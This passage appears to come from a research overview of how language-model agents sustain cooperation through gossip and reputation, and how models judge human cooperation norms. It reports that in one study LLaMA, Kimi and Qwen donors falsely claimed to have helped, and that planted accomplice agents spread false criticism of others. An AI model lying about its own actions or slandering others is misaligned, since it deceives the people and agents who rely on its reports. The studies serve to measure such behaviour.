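| GPT-4o Mini | chat | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | chat | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | chat | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
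| o4-mini | reasoning | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | reasoning | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |

Gossip raised cooperation with every model. The models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly cooperated only when it was in their interest, while some chat models, above all GPT-4o Mini, helped even when it was not. In a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues, reasoning models cooperated far less than some ordinary ones in a game about contributing to a common fund. Given Zhu and colleagues' results, that low cooperation need not mean that reasoning makes models selfish in every setting.

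The contrast between the two types has exceptions, however. DeepSeek's chat mode followed the theory almost as closely as its reasoning mode, and Kimi helped half the time when the future hardly counted. The weaker models also reacted strongly to details of the setup. When agents could no longer write down reflections and consult them later, Kimi and Qwen stopped cooperating altogether, while Gemini Flash-Lite and LLaMA cooperated almost all the time.

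Much of the benefit of gossip seems to come from agents agreeing on what messages mean. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1, with no agreed meaning, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98 to 20 per cent. Once all agents knew that 1 meant approval, it rose to 99 per cent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such signals can't replace judgements in words, because four models cooperated less with them than with full messages. But those models' results varied so much between runs that the differences could easily be due to chance.

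### Defectors and liars among the agents

Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help and never gossiped. The others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. Zhu and colleagues also tested two accomplices who refused to help anyone, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the accomplices.

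The rules of the game limited these liars. Only recipients sent messages and no pair met twice, so an accomplice could receive false praise from its partner only once, and the two together could slander an ordinary agent at most twice. Liars who could repeat a rumour without limit would be a harder test.

Cooperation suffered more when donors reported on themselves. DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini kept cooperating and told the truth at least 97 per cent of the time. But cooperation fell from 94 to 15 per cent with LLaMA, from 73 to 22 with Kimi and from 69 to 0 with Qwen. LLaMA donors were honest in 15 per cent of rounds, exactly as often as they helped, as would happen if they always claimed to have helped. The recipient's message would normally contradict a false claim, so these donors gained little by lying and lost the benefits of cooperation.

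Gossip also worked in a simulated market where sellers could save money by supplying poor products. Once buyers could post reviews, the share of high-quality products rose from 11 to 99 per cent with DeepSeek's reasoning mode. It rose only from 0 to 13 per cent with GPT-4o Mini, which was among the least responsive models here although it had cooperated most readily in the donation game.

The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. *CoopEval*, a 2026 comparison of ways to sustain cooperation, found that more recent models consistently defect in one-time social dilemmas, with or without reasoning switched on. It tested reputation systems, repeated play, mediators to whom players can delegate their decisions, and contracts that make payments depend on the outcome. Contracts and mediators worked best. According to the Cooperative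 AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, all four methods have strong theoretical guarantees but differed sharply in practice. One likely reason is that reputation makes cooperation possible without ruling out defection, while a binding contract can make defection unprofitable whatever the others do. Unlike gossip, however, contracts need someone to enforce them.

### Language models as judges of people

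People may also ask a language model what to think of somebody, and the model then supplies the assessment rule. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of one person (the donor) helping or refusing to help another (the recipient). Each description stated whether the model already considered the recipient good or bad, and asked for a one-word judgment of the donor. The descriptions varied in wording, in what the recipient needed, and in the gender and region that the names suggested.

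All the models except the small Llama 2 7B generally rated helping a good recipient as good and refusing one as bad. Their ratings varied more when the recipient was bad. Most rated helping a bad recipient as good but differed on refusals, which places them between image scoring and Simple Standing. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards Shunning. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no clear rule. Within most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards Simple Standing.

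Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who adopt a model's verdicts as their own and imitate those who earn more. With b = 5c, error rates of 1 per cent and shared reputations, the share of encounters that led to help depended heavily on the norm:

| Norm closest to the model's verdicts | Encounters that lead to help |
|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 96% |
| Simple Standing | 75% |
| Image scoring | 51% |
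| Shunning | 24% |

Small departures from a norm also affected cooperation. GPT-4o judged conduct towards bad recipients much as Simple Standing does, but it sometimes approved of refusing to help good ones, and cooperation was low when its judgments determined reputations.

The ranking changed when people held private opinions. Llama 3.3 70B's norm, which did best with shared reputations, then produced almost no cooperation, as one would expect of a norm so close to Stern Judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was similar to image scoring, supported moderate cooperation in both cases.

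People who all consult one model can still disagree, because each person's question includes their own opinion of the recipient and the model builds on it. A model that kept a single record for everybody would work more like the shared source of gossip described earlier and might make Stern Judging safe again, but everyone would then share the model's mistakes.

Instructions could shift the models' verdicts, though not always helpfully. When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximize cooperation, all those tested moved towards image scoring. This would help if opinions were private, or if the model had started near Shunning. With shared reputations, it would make a model near Simple Standing worse at promoting cooperation. Asking models to imagine themselves in the donor's place moved Phi-4 towards Simple Standing but Llama 3.1 8B towards Shunning.

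Newer models have replaced many of the 21, so the specific rankings are out of date. The simulation also assumes that everyone follows the same model's advice completely. Nearly all the models changed their verdicts somewhat with the gender and apparent background of the people described, and more with the situation. People who described the same refusal in different words could therefore receive opposite verdicts, even if they had agreed on everyone's reputation beforehand.
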